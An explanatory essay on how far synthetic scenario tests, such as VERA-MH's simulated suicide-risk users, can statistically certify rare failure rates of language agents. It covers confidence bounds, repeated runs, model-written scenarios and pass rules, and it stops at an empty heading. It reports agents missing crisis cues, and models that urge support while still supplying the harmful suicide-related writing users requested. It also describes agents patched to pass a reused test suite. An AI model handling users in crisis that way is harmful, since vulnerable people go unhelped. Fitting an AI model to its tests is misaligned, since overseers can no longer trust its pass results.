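# How much synthetic scenario testing can certify about rare-case behavior of deployed language agents

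## What would it mean to certify how an agent behaves in rare situations?

Synthetic scenario testing checks a language agent by putting it through invented conversations. A language agent is a system built on a language model that converses with users and may act through tools, such as by looking up an order or booking an appointment. Developers invent conversations mainly for situations that are rare in ordinary use but serious when they occur, such as a user who is thinking about suicide or who describes the symptoms of a heart attack. They would like to conclude from the results that the released agent will mishandle such users no more often than some stated rate. How far the tests support that conclusion depends partly on statistics and partly on how closely the invented users resemble real ones.

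### A test conversation

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test for chatbots whose users may be at risk of suicide. Each test starts from a scenario, which is a written description of the user's circumstances, the user's goal and the conditions that count as failure. In VERA-MH, the circumstances come from one of 100 personas, which differ in traits such as age, financial stress, level of suicide risk and willingness to disclose that risk.

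Suppose the persona is a man who has just lost his job, lives alone and mentions his suicidal thoughts only in passing. A language model, called the simulated user, receives this description and instructions to write as such a person would. It asks the agent for help with a cover letter, and some messages later it remarks that none of this will matter soon. The agent can ask what he means or keep improving the letter. The exchange runs for at most 30 turns, and the simulated user may end it earlier.

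A grader, which can be a person, a program or a language model, then decides whether the conversation contains a failure. VERA-MH uses a language model, which answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions about whether the agent noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help. An agent that kept to the cover letter would do badly on the questions about noticing the risk. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, and they estimated the cost of evaluating one provider's model at about $220 in May 2026. At that price, a provider can run the test before every release.

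### The four parts of a certificate

Two hundred graded conversations are a record of what happened in those two hundred. A certificate is a claim about conversations that nobody has tested, and it has four parts:

- a population, meaning the conversations that the claim covers;
- a failure, defined closely enough for graders to recognize it;
- an upper bound on how often the failure occurs in that population;
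- a confidence level, which describes how reliable the method behind the bound is.

A complete certificate might read, "When an adult user of this assistant discloses suicidal intent, the assistant fails to offer crisis resources in at most 0.1% of conversations, at 95% confidence." The 0.1% is an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the test results do not rule out at that confidence. The 95% means that if someone repeated the whole test many times, the same method would give a bound below the true failure rate at most one time in twenty.

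A failure rate reported without its population can be applied to the wrong conversations. ABC7 News reported in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to crisis helplines and similar resources 9% of the time. The figure appears to be 100% minus the 91% score in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI had picked the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The score also measured compliance with a set of desired behaviors, so the news report changed both what counted as a failure and which conversations the rate covered.

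Even careful scores for one model can differ widely depending on the test inputs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of scenarios with several turns. The figure was 91% when it continued real conversations that older Claude models had begun. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's website, so the tested system was not quite the one people use there.

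Whether an agent passes a test can depend on how failure is defined. Axios (2026), in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis, run by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Transluce found that models increasingly advise users to seek support and, in the same response, supply the suicide-related writing they requested. Such a response passes if failure means failing to recommend support, but fails if failure means assisting with the request. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) covers an assessment whose findings OpenAI disputes. Calculating a failure rate from those two alerts requires deciding how many of the 450 prompts should have triggered one.

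A claim that sets no limit on the failure rate, such as "the agent handles crises safely", could mean one failure in ten thousand crises or, from a lenient speaker, one in fifty. If the claim also leaves out the confidence level, readers can't tell how likely the agent was to pass the test by luck. An agent that fails in 1% of crisis conversations has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure.

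An evaluator can specify the population and the failure well and still have no certificate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) considers conversations in which US users seek support regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm, and asks in how many of them per calendar year an AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The matching incident reports for 2024 described two individual suicides. Those for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite narratives. Nobody can calculate a rate from these reports, because they don't include a count of the conversations that went well, and a bad conversation that leads to no injury or lawsuit is rarely reported.

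### Checklists and proofs

Passing a checklist shows less than a certificate would. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Some advertised protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Others failed. Testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts. Such tests can provide good evidence of a defect, because a promised feature that does not work is a problem whatever its exact failure rate. They provide much weaker evidence of safety. If ChatGPT had passed every item, the result would show that it can behave well on those prompts, but would not put an upper bound on how often it behaves badly elsewhere.

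A proof is stronger than a statistical certificate, which allows failures up to a bound and has a stated risk that the bound is wrong. A proof covers every input in a defined set without exception, so it has no confidence level. Engineers can prove some properties of the software around a language model, such as that a crisis banner appears whenever a risk score passes a threshold. But nobody has a formula for "this user is in danger", so engineers have to test whether the score is high for the right users.

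### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because the situation seldom arises, or because the agent seldom fails once it has arisen. The situation frequency, written π, is how often a kind of situation arises in real use. The conditional failure rate, written q, is how often the agent fails in that situation. The overall rate of such failures is their product:

overall failure rate = π × q

The product alone can mislead because it doesn't show q, the rate at which the agent fails in a crisis, which is the only rate that matters to the person in crisis. If the agent fails once per million conversations, a crisis may occur in one in 1,000 conversations and the agent may fail in one in 1,000 of those crises. But a crisis may also occur in only one in 100,000 conversations, with the agent failing in one in ten.

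An audit of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, illustrates both quantities. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 20,000 real conversations; most of the team work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model flagged conversations that might contain suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinical psychologists reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had not caught. They found three, or 0.015% of the sample, in which a user mentioned self-injury without suicidal intent and received no crisis resources. *Chatbot Safety* (MindSite News, 2026) puts the number of flagged conversations at 800, so π was about 4% and q was three out of 800, or about 0.38%. A reader who took 0.015% as Ash's failure rate in a crisis would underestimate that rate by a factor of 25.

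Both estimates are rough. Some flagged conversations probably involved no real risk, which would make the true π smaller and the true q larger. The estimates also leave out failures in conversations that the language model never flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on real-world failures.

### Messages, conversations and user-weeks

Both π and q are undefined until we choose a unit, usually the message, the conversation or the user-week (one user active in one week). In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of π for ChatGPT in two of these units.

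| Situation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For psychosis and mania, the weekly share of users is seven times the share of messages, though both describe the same traffic. One message is enough to put a user in the weekly count, while all of that user's other messages enlarge the denominator of the message share. The two suicide figures also differ in definition, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure does not. Adding up the rows would count some users more than once, because they show signs of more than one kind of risk.

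To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as each situation and estimated how much of its real traffic fits them. It called the result an "initial analysis", gave no margin of error, and warned that the estimates may "change materially" as its definitions and methods develop and as users' behavior shifts. The estimates are difficult partly because the situations are so rare. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 0.23% of all users. About four in ten of the flagged users would not be in crisis.

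OpenAI's later posts have not updated the frequencies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million. If the rate is still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) gives a newer, per-conversation figure for a much broader situation. It reports that about 6% of a random sample of one million conversations were requests for personal guidance. Chance hardly affects a sample that large, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as guidance.

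The choice of unit also changes q. An agent that mishandles 0.1% of messages from people in crisis will mishandle about 2% of conversations that contain twenty such messages, if its errors are independent and a single error makes the whole conversation count as mishandled. Some failures appear only across several messages or conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless on their own but not when read with an earlier, separate conversation. VERA-MH grades each conversation separately, so it cannot detect that kind of failure.

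### A running example

Suppose an assistant has 10 million weekly users, and we measure in user-weeks. Let π, the share of user-weeks in which the rare situation occurs, be 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The assistant then encounters 15,000 users in crisis every week. If q, its failure rate with those users, is 0.1%, it fails 15 of them a week. Across all users, that is 1.5 failures per million user-weeks, a rate that would look negligible on almost any dashboard.

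To support a claim that q is below 0.1%, the developer needs roughly 3,000 crisis cases without a failure, as the next section shows. Collecting them by sampling users uniformly takes about 2 million user-weeks (3,000 / 0.0015), which is only a fifth of one week's traffic for this assistant. But the developer has to find the 3,000 cases among the 2 million with a detector that makes mistakes, and an unreleased version has no traffic to sample. Collecting the data after release would mean testing an unproven agent on people in danger. A smaller service with 10,000 weekly users would also need almost four years, because it would meet only 15 people in crisis a week.

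Developers therefore use written scenarios. A developer can produce 3,000 crisis conversations in a short time without harming anyone, because each one begins with the rare situation already in place. For the same reason, the conversations carry no information about π, the rate at which the situation occurs in deployment. In VERA-MH, clinicians set the mix of personas at 30% high risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none, so the 90% at some risk would be the same if real crises were ten times as common. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes test sets built instead around cases that existing models were not yet handling well.

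The mix also affects what a suite can establish about q. If an agent fails 0.4% of high-risk users and 0.05% of users at medium or low risk, its q is about 0.17% over VERA-MH's at-risk personas, a third of whom are at high risk. Its q in actual use is about 0.07% if only one in twenty real users in crisis is at high risk. A developer needs information from real conversations to choose between these numbers, and outside testers seldom have it. For Transluce's study, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and shared anonymized patterns, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic.

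## How many test conversations does a claim about rare failures need?

The figure of 3,000 clean crisis conversations comes from a short calculation. Suppose an agent fails in a share q of some population of conversations, and a developer draws n of them at random and runs each once. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − q. If the outcomes are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − q)^n.

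If an agent fails in 1% of conversations, the probability of seeing no failures in n test conversations first drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer who sees no failures in 299 conversations can therefore rule out failure rates of 1% or higher at 95% confidence.

### The zero-failure rule

The upper confidence bound after n clean tests is the value of q that solves

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Solving for n instead shows that a bound of q requires n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) clean tests. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is about −q, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/q. The bound after n clean tests is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

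| Upper bound on q | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Making a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many tests, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. Getting thousands of conversations that count as separate pieces of evidence is usually harder than paying for them. At VERA-MH's price of about $1.10 per conversation, 2,995 conversations would cost about $3,300 and 29,956 about $33,000.

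Many test suites are much smaller, and a perfect score on them rules out only high failure rates. With 50 tests and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. With 100 tests the limit is 3.0%, and with 200 it is 1.5%. The assistant in the running example meets 15,000 users in crisis a week, so a failure rate of 5.8% would mean about 870 mishandled users a week. The agent may be much better than that, or even perfect, but 50 tests are not enough to distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails in one crisis out of twenty.

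These bounds, like the tests, are per conversation. A bound per user-week would be higher if users in crisis have several conversations a week.

### Bounds after one or more failures

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of q at which an agent would have exactly a 5% chance of k or fewer failures. With no failures, this is the equation above. With one failure, the equation has to include every way in which exactly one of the n conversations could have gone wrong:

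(1 − q)^n + n × q × (1 − q)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For large n, the solutions are close to a constant divided by n.

| Failures | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Bound after 3,000 tests | Tests needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% | about 7,750 |

Three failures in 3,000 tests is an observed rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be more than twice as high. The developer has to decide separately how many failures to tolerate before release.

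Statistical software usually prints a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. After n tests with no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n, compared with 3.0/n for a one-sided interval, so 100 clean tests give 3.6% or 3.0% depending on the method. Both are correct, but the one-sided version suits a certificate better because a certificate only needs the upper limit.

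### Why the usual error bar fails

Evaluators who put error bars on language-model scores mostly use a simpler formula, the normal approximation. It takes the observed failure rate, here written q̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where

standard error = √(q̂ × (1 − q̂) / n)

If the tests find no failures, q̂ and its standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0% whether the developer ran 20 tests or 20,000.

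In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals miss the true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with known accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

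The error is much larger when failures are rare. If an agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The formula then gives a failure rate of zero with zero uncertainty, so a bound that should be too low at most 5% of the time is too low at least 37% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (another approximation) or a simple Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson unnecessarily wide. That advice is sensible for ordinary accuracy scores, but less so for certificates. After 1,000 clean tests, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian bounds are both about 0.30%, and the Wilson bound is 0.27%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.27% would have a 6.7% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the Wilson bound falls slightly short of its stated confidence. Clopper-Pearson is more conservative, which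 is better when failures endanger people.

Official guidance has begun to recommend reporting such figures. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on testing language models and agents, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond a test's intended scope. When a test finds no failures, only the confidence interval is useful.

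### Intervals offered as certification

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explicitly present Clopper-Pearson intervals as certification. Lumos is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. The programmer builds a graph with nodes such as questions, obstacles or weather conditions, and sets each node's probability of being picked. The program draws prompts independently, sends them to the model, has a separate judge mark each response as acceptable or not, and computes the interval from those judgments. To test whole conversations, it can draw random paths through a graph of related harmful questions and ask the questions on each path in order.

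In one experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated driving scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. With 200 scenes in each kind of weather, the 95% interval for the share of correct answers was 78% to 88% at noon in clear weather, and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

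This certificate covers the scenes that the program can generate, in the proportions that the programmer chose. It doesn't cover photographs of real wet roads. The guarantee is sound for the generated scenes because the program draws its prompts independently, which is true of few hand-assembled test suites. Two hundred samples are plenty to expose a model that is wrong nine times out of ten, but far too few to rule out rare failures, because even 200 correct answers would leave a possible failure rate of up to 1.8% by the same two-sided method.

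### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one, and this takes many more tests than bounding the failure rate of either. Suppose the old version fails 0.2% of the time and the new one 0.1%. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

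conversations with each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket adds up the random variation in single outcomes for the two versions, and the denominator is the square of the difference between their failure rates.

If the developer tested each version on 3,000 conversations, they would expect about six failures from the old version and three from the new one. About one time in five, the new version would by chance show at least as many failures as the old one, even though it is safer.

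Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same questions and analyzing the differences question by question. This reduces the number of scenarios needed if the versions tend to fail in the same ones, but not if their failures are unrelated. In the best case, where the new version fails only in scenarios where the old one also fails, about 7,900 scenarios are enough.

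### Running the same scenario many times

All of these numbers hold only if the tests are independent. A developer with 50 scenarios can run each 20 times and collect 1,000 conversations, but the 20 runs of one scenario have the same user, the same problem and much the same wording. If the agent handles that scenario well once, it will probably do so again.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the runs are. It is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. When failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a scenario which has produced one failure will produce another on the next run. At ρ = 0, a repeat is worth as much as a new scenario, and at ρ = 1 it is worth nothing. With m runs per scenario, the loss of information is the design effect:

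design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would give as much information as the ones actually run. It equals the number of conversations divided by the design effect. With 20 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 149 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is near 2%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were independent.

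| ρ | Effective sample size of 50 scenarios × 20 runs | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 0.744 | 66 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Running the 50 scenarios more times would barely help, because at ρ = 0.3 their effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167.

The design effect describes variances, so a bound calculated from it is only approximate, but a simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose the agent fails 30% of the time in a few scenarios and never in the others. Twenty runs per scenario would almost certainly expose any bad one, so a test with no failures shows that none of the 50 is bad. By the zero-failure rule, up to 5.8% of the scenarios the developer could have drawn may still be bad. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 30% of 5.8%, or about 1.7%.

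Miller brought clustered standard errors, the correction for dependent questions, from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. One of Miller's examples is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) later applied the same analysis to repeated runs in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two different prompts. The median ρ was 0.744 (range 0.59 to 0.95). On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%.

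Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with the help of search and other tools. They ran each question up to 64 times, and they show why a fixed budget should go to new tasks first. In their example, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run forty times each. (Readers should avoid the paper's basic standard-error formula, which treats all the runs as independent.)

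Counting repeated runs as independent can make a test seem much larger than it is. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs. Treating every run as independent would have understated the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5, so the analysis uses the 225 scenarios as its unit. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) counts its 15 tasks, not the five repetitions of each, and treats its intervals as descriptions of those tasks.

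Whether repeated runs count in full depends on which population the certificate covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. In the example above, 1,000 clean runs show that the agent's average failure rate on those 50 scenarios is below 0.3%. For the wider population, which is what matters after release, they support a bound of only about 2%. The runs also give little information about any single scenario, since 20 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 13.9%.

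Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its replies are) to make the runs agree, because this changes the behavior under test and can even increase the variation between questions.

### Choosing ρ when nothing has failed

If a test suite produces no failures, the developer can't estimate ρ from it and has to assume a value. Zhou and colleagues calculate ρ by dividing the variation between problems by the total variation, and both are zero if every run passes. Clustered standard errors don't help, because they are also zero when every score is the same.

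Values of ρ from other tests are a weak guide. The measurements on GAIA and on programming problems come from tasks that agents often fail, and nobody knows whether rare failures in crisis conversations repeat as reliably. The closest case may be GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where the rare outcome was success. It answered 6.6% of them correctly, and ρ was 0.304.

The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which counts each scenario once however often the developer runs it. If an agent passed VERA-MH's 100 personas twice each without a failure, the bound would be 3.0% at ρ = 1, 1.9% at ρ = 0.3, and 1.5% if all 200 conversations were treated as independent. The choice of ρ matters much less with two runs per persona than with twenty.

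### How varied are model-written scenarios?

If repeats add little, the developer needs new scenarios, and the cheapest way to get thousands of them is to ask a language model. But language models tend to reuse ideas. For example, *Synonymix* (2026) used a language model to write fictional life stories. The facts differed, but several stories mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and the "kitchen floor". A sampling method meant to bring out less likely stories did not remove the pattern.

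*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models the same open-ended questions and found that different models often gave very similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the evidence does not establish such a general claim. In their own tests, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The original work also had no human answers for comparison. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so developers can reduce the similarity.

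Detailed personas don't guarantee varied behavior either. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country and hobbies. They had every persona fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. For all but one of the models, the personas' answers were more tightly clustered than the people's, and the most extreme model chose the middle option 83.7% of the time. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gap. But the most extreme model also gave some of the most varied answers to moral questions, so a result from one task may not carry over to another, such as playing a person in crisis.

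Better generators can make tests more varied. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, used an automated search to improve the program that writes personas. The resulting personas covered 82% of the space of possible answers to new questionnaires, compared with 65% for personas from a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had revised to increase diversity. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) found that its persona-based harmful scenarios were more spread out than most existing test sets. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that simple generation "collapsed" in 34% of cases for exam questions but only 4% for packaging ideas, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the subject. The paper's own method never collapsed.

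*NexForge* (2026) reports no near-duplicates among 5,600 scenarios for training agents, but it checked this with the same text-similarity model used to filter them, so the result mainly confirms that the filter worked. More importantly, differently worded scenarios can still trigger the same flaw. An agent that overlooks indirect hints of suicide will overlook them in a cover letter, a recipe and a travel plan, and a similarity score would count those as three very different tests.

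If each scenario is an independent draw from the same generator, the zero-failure rule still holds even if the scenarios are repetitive, but only for the mix that the generator produces. Suppose 3,000 scenarios produce no failures, and 80% of them involve losing a job. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for the whole mix, but 0.5% for the 600 scenarios that don't involve losing a job. A theme that makes up 1% of the mix is tested only 30 times, so the agent could be failing in up to 9.5% of conversations on that theme. Themes that the generator never produces are not tested.

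If the developer instead writes 30 templates and has a model produce 100 variations of each, the scenarios within a template are correlated, much like repeated runs. Even a small correlation of ρ = 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The 3,000 scenarios then provide as much information as about 504 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, also treats the number of test items and their variety as separate qualities. More items increase a test's statistical power, and more diverse items support broader conclusions. The guidance mostly covers what models can do and leaves tests of how they tend to behave for possible future publications.

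### Repairing an agent and testing it again

A test suite also stops supporting a bound once the developer has used it to fix the agent. Suppose an agent fails six of 3,000 scenarios. The developer studies the six conversations, changes the agent's instructions and reruns the suite, and nothing fails. The zero-failure rule would now put q below 0.1%, but that bound isn't valid because the developer used the same scenarios to make the fix.

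But the changes may have fixed only those six scenarios. If so, the agent still fails about 0.2% of other scenarios, and 3,000 new ones would produce about six failures. The zero-failure rule works because an agent with q = 0.2% has only a 0.25% chance of passing 3,000 tests that played no part in its design. Once the developer has fitted the agent to the tests, the agent can be certain to pass them, whatever its failure rate on other scenarios.

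Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely, even if every attempt uses new scenarios. An agent with q = 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests. If a developer tries fourteen such versions, each on a fresh suite, it is more likely than not that at least one will pass. Developers can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the planned attempts. For ten attempts, each version must meet a 99.5% standard, which takes 5,296 clean tests instead of 2,995.

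Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied how often such reuse misleads. Across 200 rounds, they had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies land by type of forest cover, and they tested every change on the same evaluation set. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which changes were real improvements. Under the usual acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

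Sun and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the information that the process proposing changes gets from the evaluation set. It receives only the decision to accept or reject each change, never the score or which examples went wrong. Each new proposal can then depend on the evaluation set only through the list of past decisions. The number of possible lists is limited, so they can divide the permitted error among them. In their experiment, this method accepted no false changes, and its final programs were almost as good as the best of the others.

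The same reasoning applies to a developer who wants to certify an agent. Suppose an outside evaluator keeps the scenarios secret, answers only "pass" or "fail", and allows at most ten attempts, ending at the first pass. Every answer before that pass is "fail", so the developer learns nothing about individual scenarios. The evaluator can use the same 5,296 scenarios each time and still support a 0.1% bound at 95% confidence, provided they are independent draws from the population the certificate covers. If the evaluator returns the failed conversations, the developer can fix those failures, but the next certificate needs new scenarios.

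Some evaluators already keep their tests secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a program to evaluate models independently on blind datasets, and NAAIMES advises keeping questions or answers private so models can't learn them in training. A developer without an outside evaluator can keep two suites, one for finding and fixing failures and a sealed one for certification.

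## How should a pass threshold be set?

A developer with a sealed test suite still has to decide which result would justify release. The calculations so far have used an assumed limit, such as 0.1%. The right limit depends on how much harm the failures would do and how much the developer is prepared to accept.

### From harm to a tolerated rate

The tolerated rate is the highest conditional failure rate at which the developer would accept release. One way to find it is to write down the harm expected in a year:

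harm per year = situations per year × q × severity

Severity is the average harm that one failure adds, compared with a good response. The assistant in the running example meets 15,000 users in crisis a week, or 780,000 a year if we count a user again in each new week. Suppose that one failure in 100 leads to a serious injury that a good response would have prevented, and that the developer will accept at most eight such injuries a year. The tolerated rate is then

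8 / (780,000 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%

The severity figure is a guess. It would be hard to measure, because that would require knowing what each user would have done after a better reply. If one failure in ten led to an injury, the tolerated rate would be 0.01%.

If the limit stays at eight injuries, the tolerated rate falls as the service grows. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users above one billion, the size of the largest service in this table.

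| Weekly users | Crises per year | Tolerated rate | Clean tests at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 780 | no limit | none |
| 10 million | 780,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 million | 7.8 million | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 billion | 78 million | 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The smallest service would cause about eight injuries a year even if it failed every user in crisis, so the calculation sets no limit on it. Its users need a second limit, based on how they would fare without the agent. Suppose that in a given week 20 of every 100,000 people in crisis would be seriously harmed without the agent, and 15 would be if the agent always responded well. The agent then prevents five injuries per 100,000 people and causes 100,000 × q × 0.01, or 1,000 × q. It leaves users worse off on average once q exceeds 0.5%.

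The developer should use the lower of the two limits, which is 0.5% for the small service and 0.1% for the assistant in the running example. Even below 0.5%, the agent may injure some people who would have been safe without it, so the developer may want to stay well under the break-even point.

People can reasonably disagree about whether the limit should tighten as a service grows. Some may argue that the tolerated rate should stay the same, so that the acceptable number of injuries grows with the number of users. A person in crisis faces the same risk from an agent with q = 0.1% whether it has ten thousand other users or a billion, and a larger service also helps more people. Others may argue for a fixed number of injuries, because one flawed update reaches every user of a large service at once and its developer can afford more tests. At VERA-MH's price, 300,000 conversations would cost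 about $330,000.

These limits apply per user-week, but a test usually covers one conversation. If people in crisis have three conversations a week and failures are independent, the limit per conversation is about a third as high. The examples below assume one conversation a week.

### The two errors of a pass rule

Manufacturers face a similar problem and use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the simplest version, in which an inspector tests n items and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. For a language agent, the pass rule consists of n, the number of test conversations, and c, the number of failures allowed.

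A pass rule can pass an agent whose failure rate is at or above the tolerated rate. Statisticians call the chance of this the consumer's risk, because users bear the harm. The rule can also fail an agent whose failure rate is well below the tolerated rate, and the chance of that is the producer's risk. NIST gives typical values between 1% and 20% for each. A certificate at 95% confidence corresponds to a consumer's risk of 5%.

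The operating characteristic curve shows both errors at once, by plotting the chance of passing against the agent's true failure rate:

chance of passing = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n conversations fail. The table gives points on the curve for two pass rules, both designed for a tolerated rate of 1%.

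| True failure rate | 299 tests, no failures allowed | 628 tests, two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% pass | over 99.9% pass |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Passing under either rule supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, but the longer test is less likely to reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail the shorter test about 25% of the time and the longer test only 3% of the time. In the running example, the tolerated rate is 0.1%, so both tests would have to be about ten times as long.

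The developer has to choose the rule before seeing any results. Suppose a developer plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and decides to run another 329 and apply the more lenient rule to the total. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 8%. NIST also describes double sampling plans, which plan for a possible second round from the start. The developer can then set the limits for the two rounds so that the combined chance of passing such an agent stays at 5%.

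### Why "95% passed" is not a limit on risk

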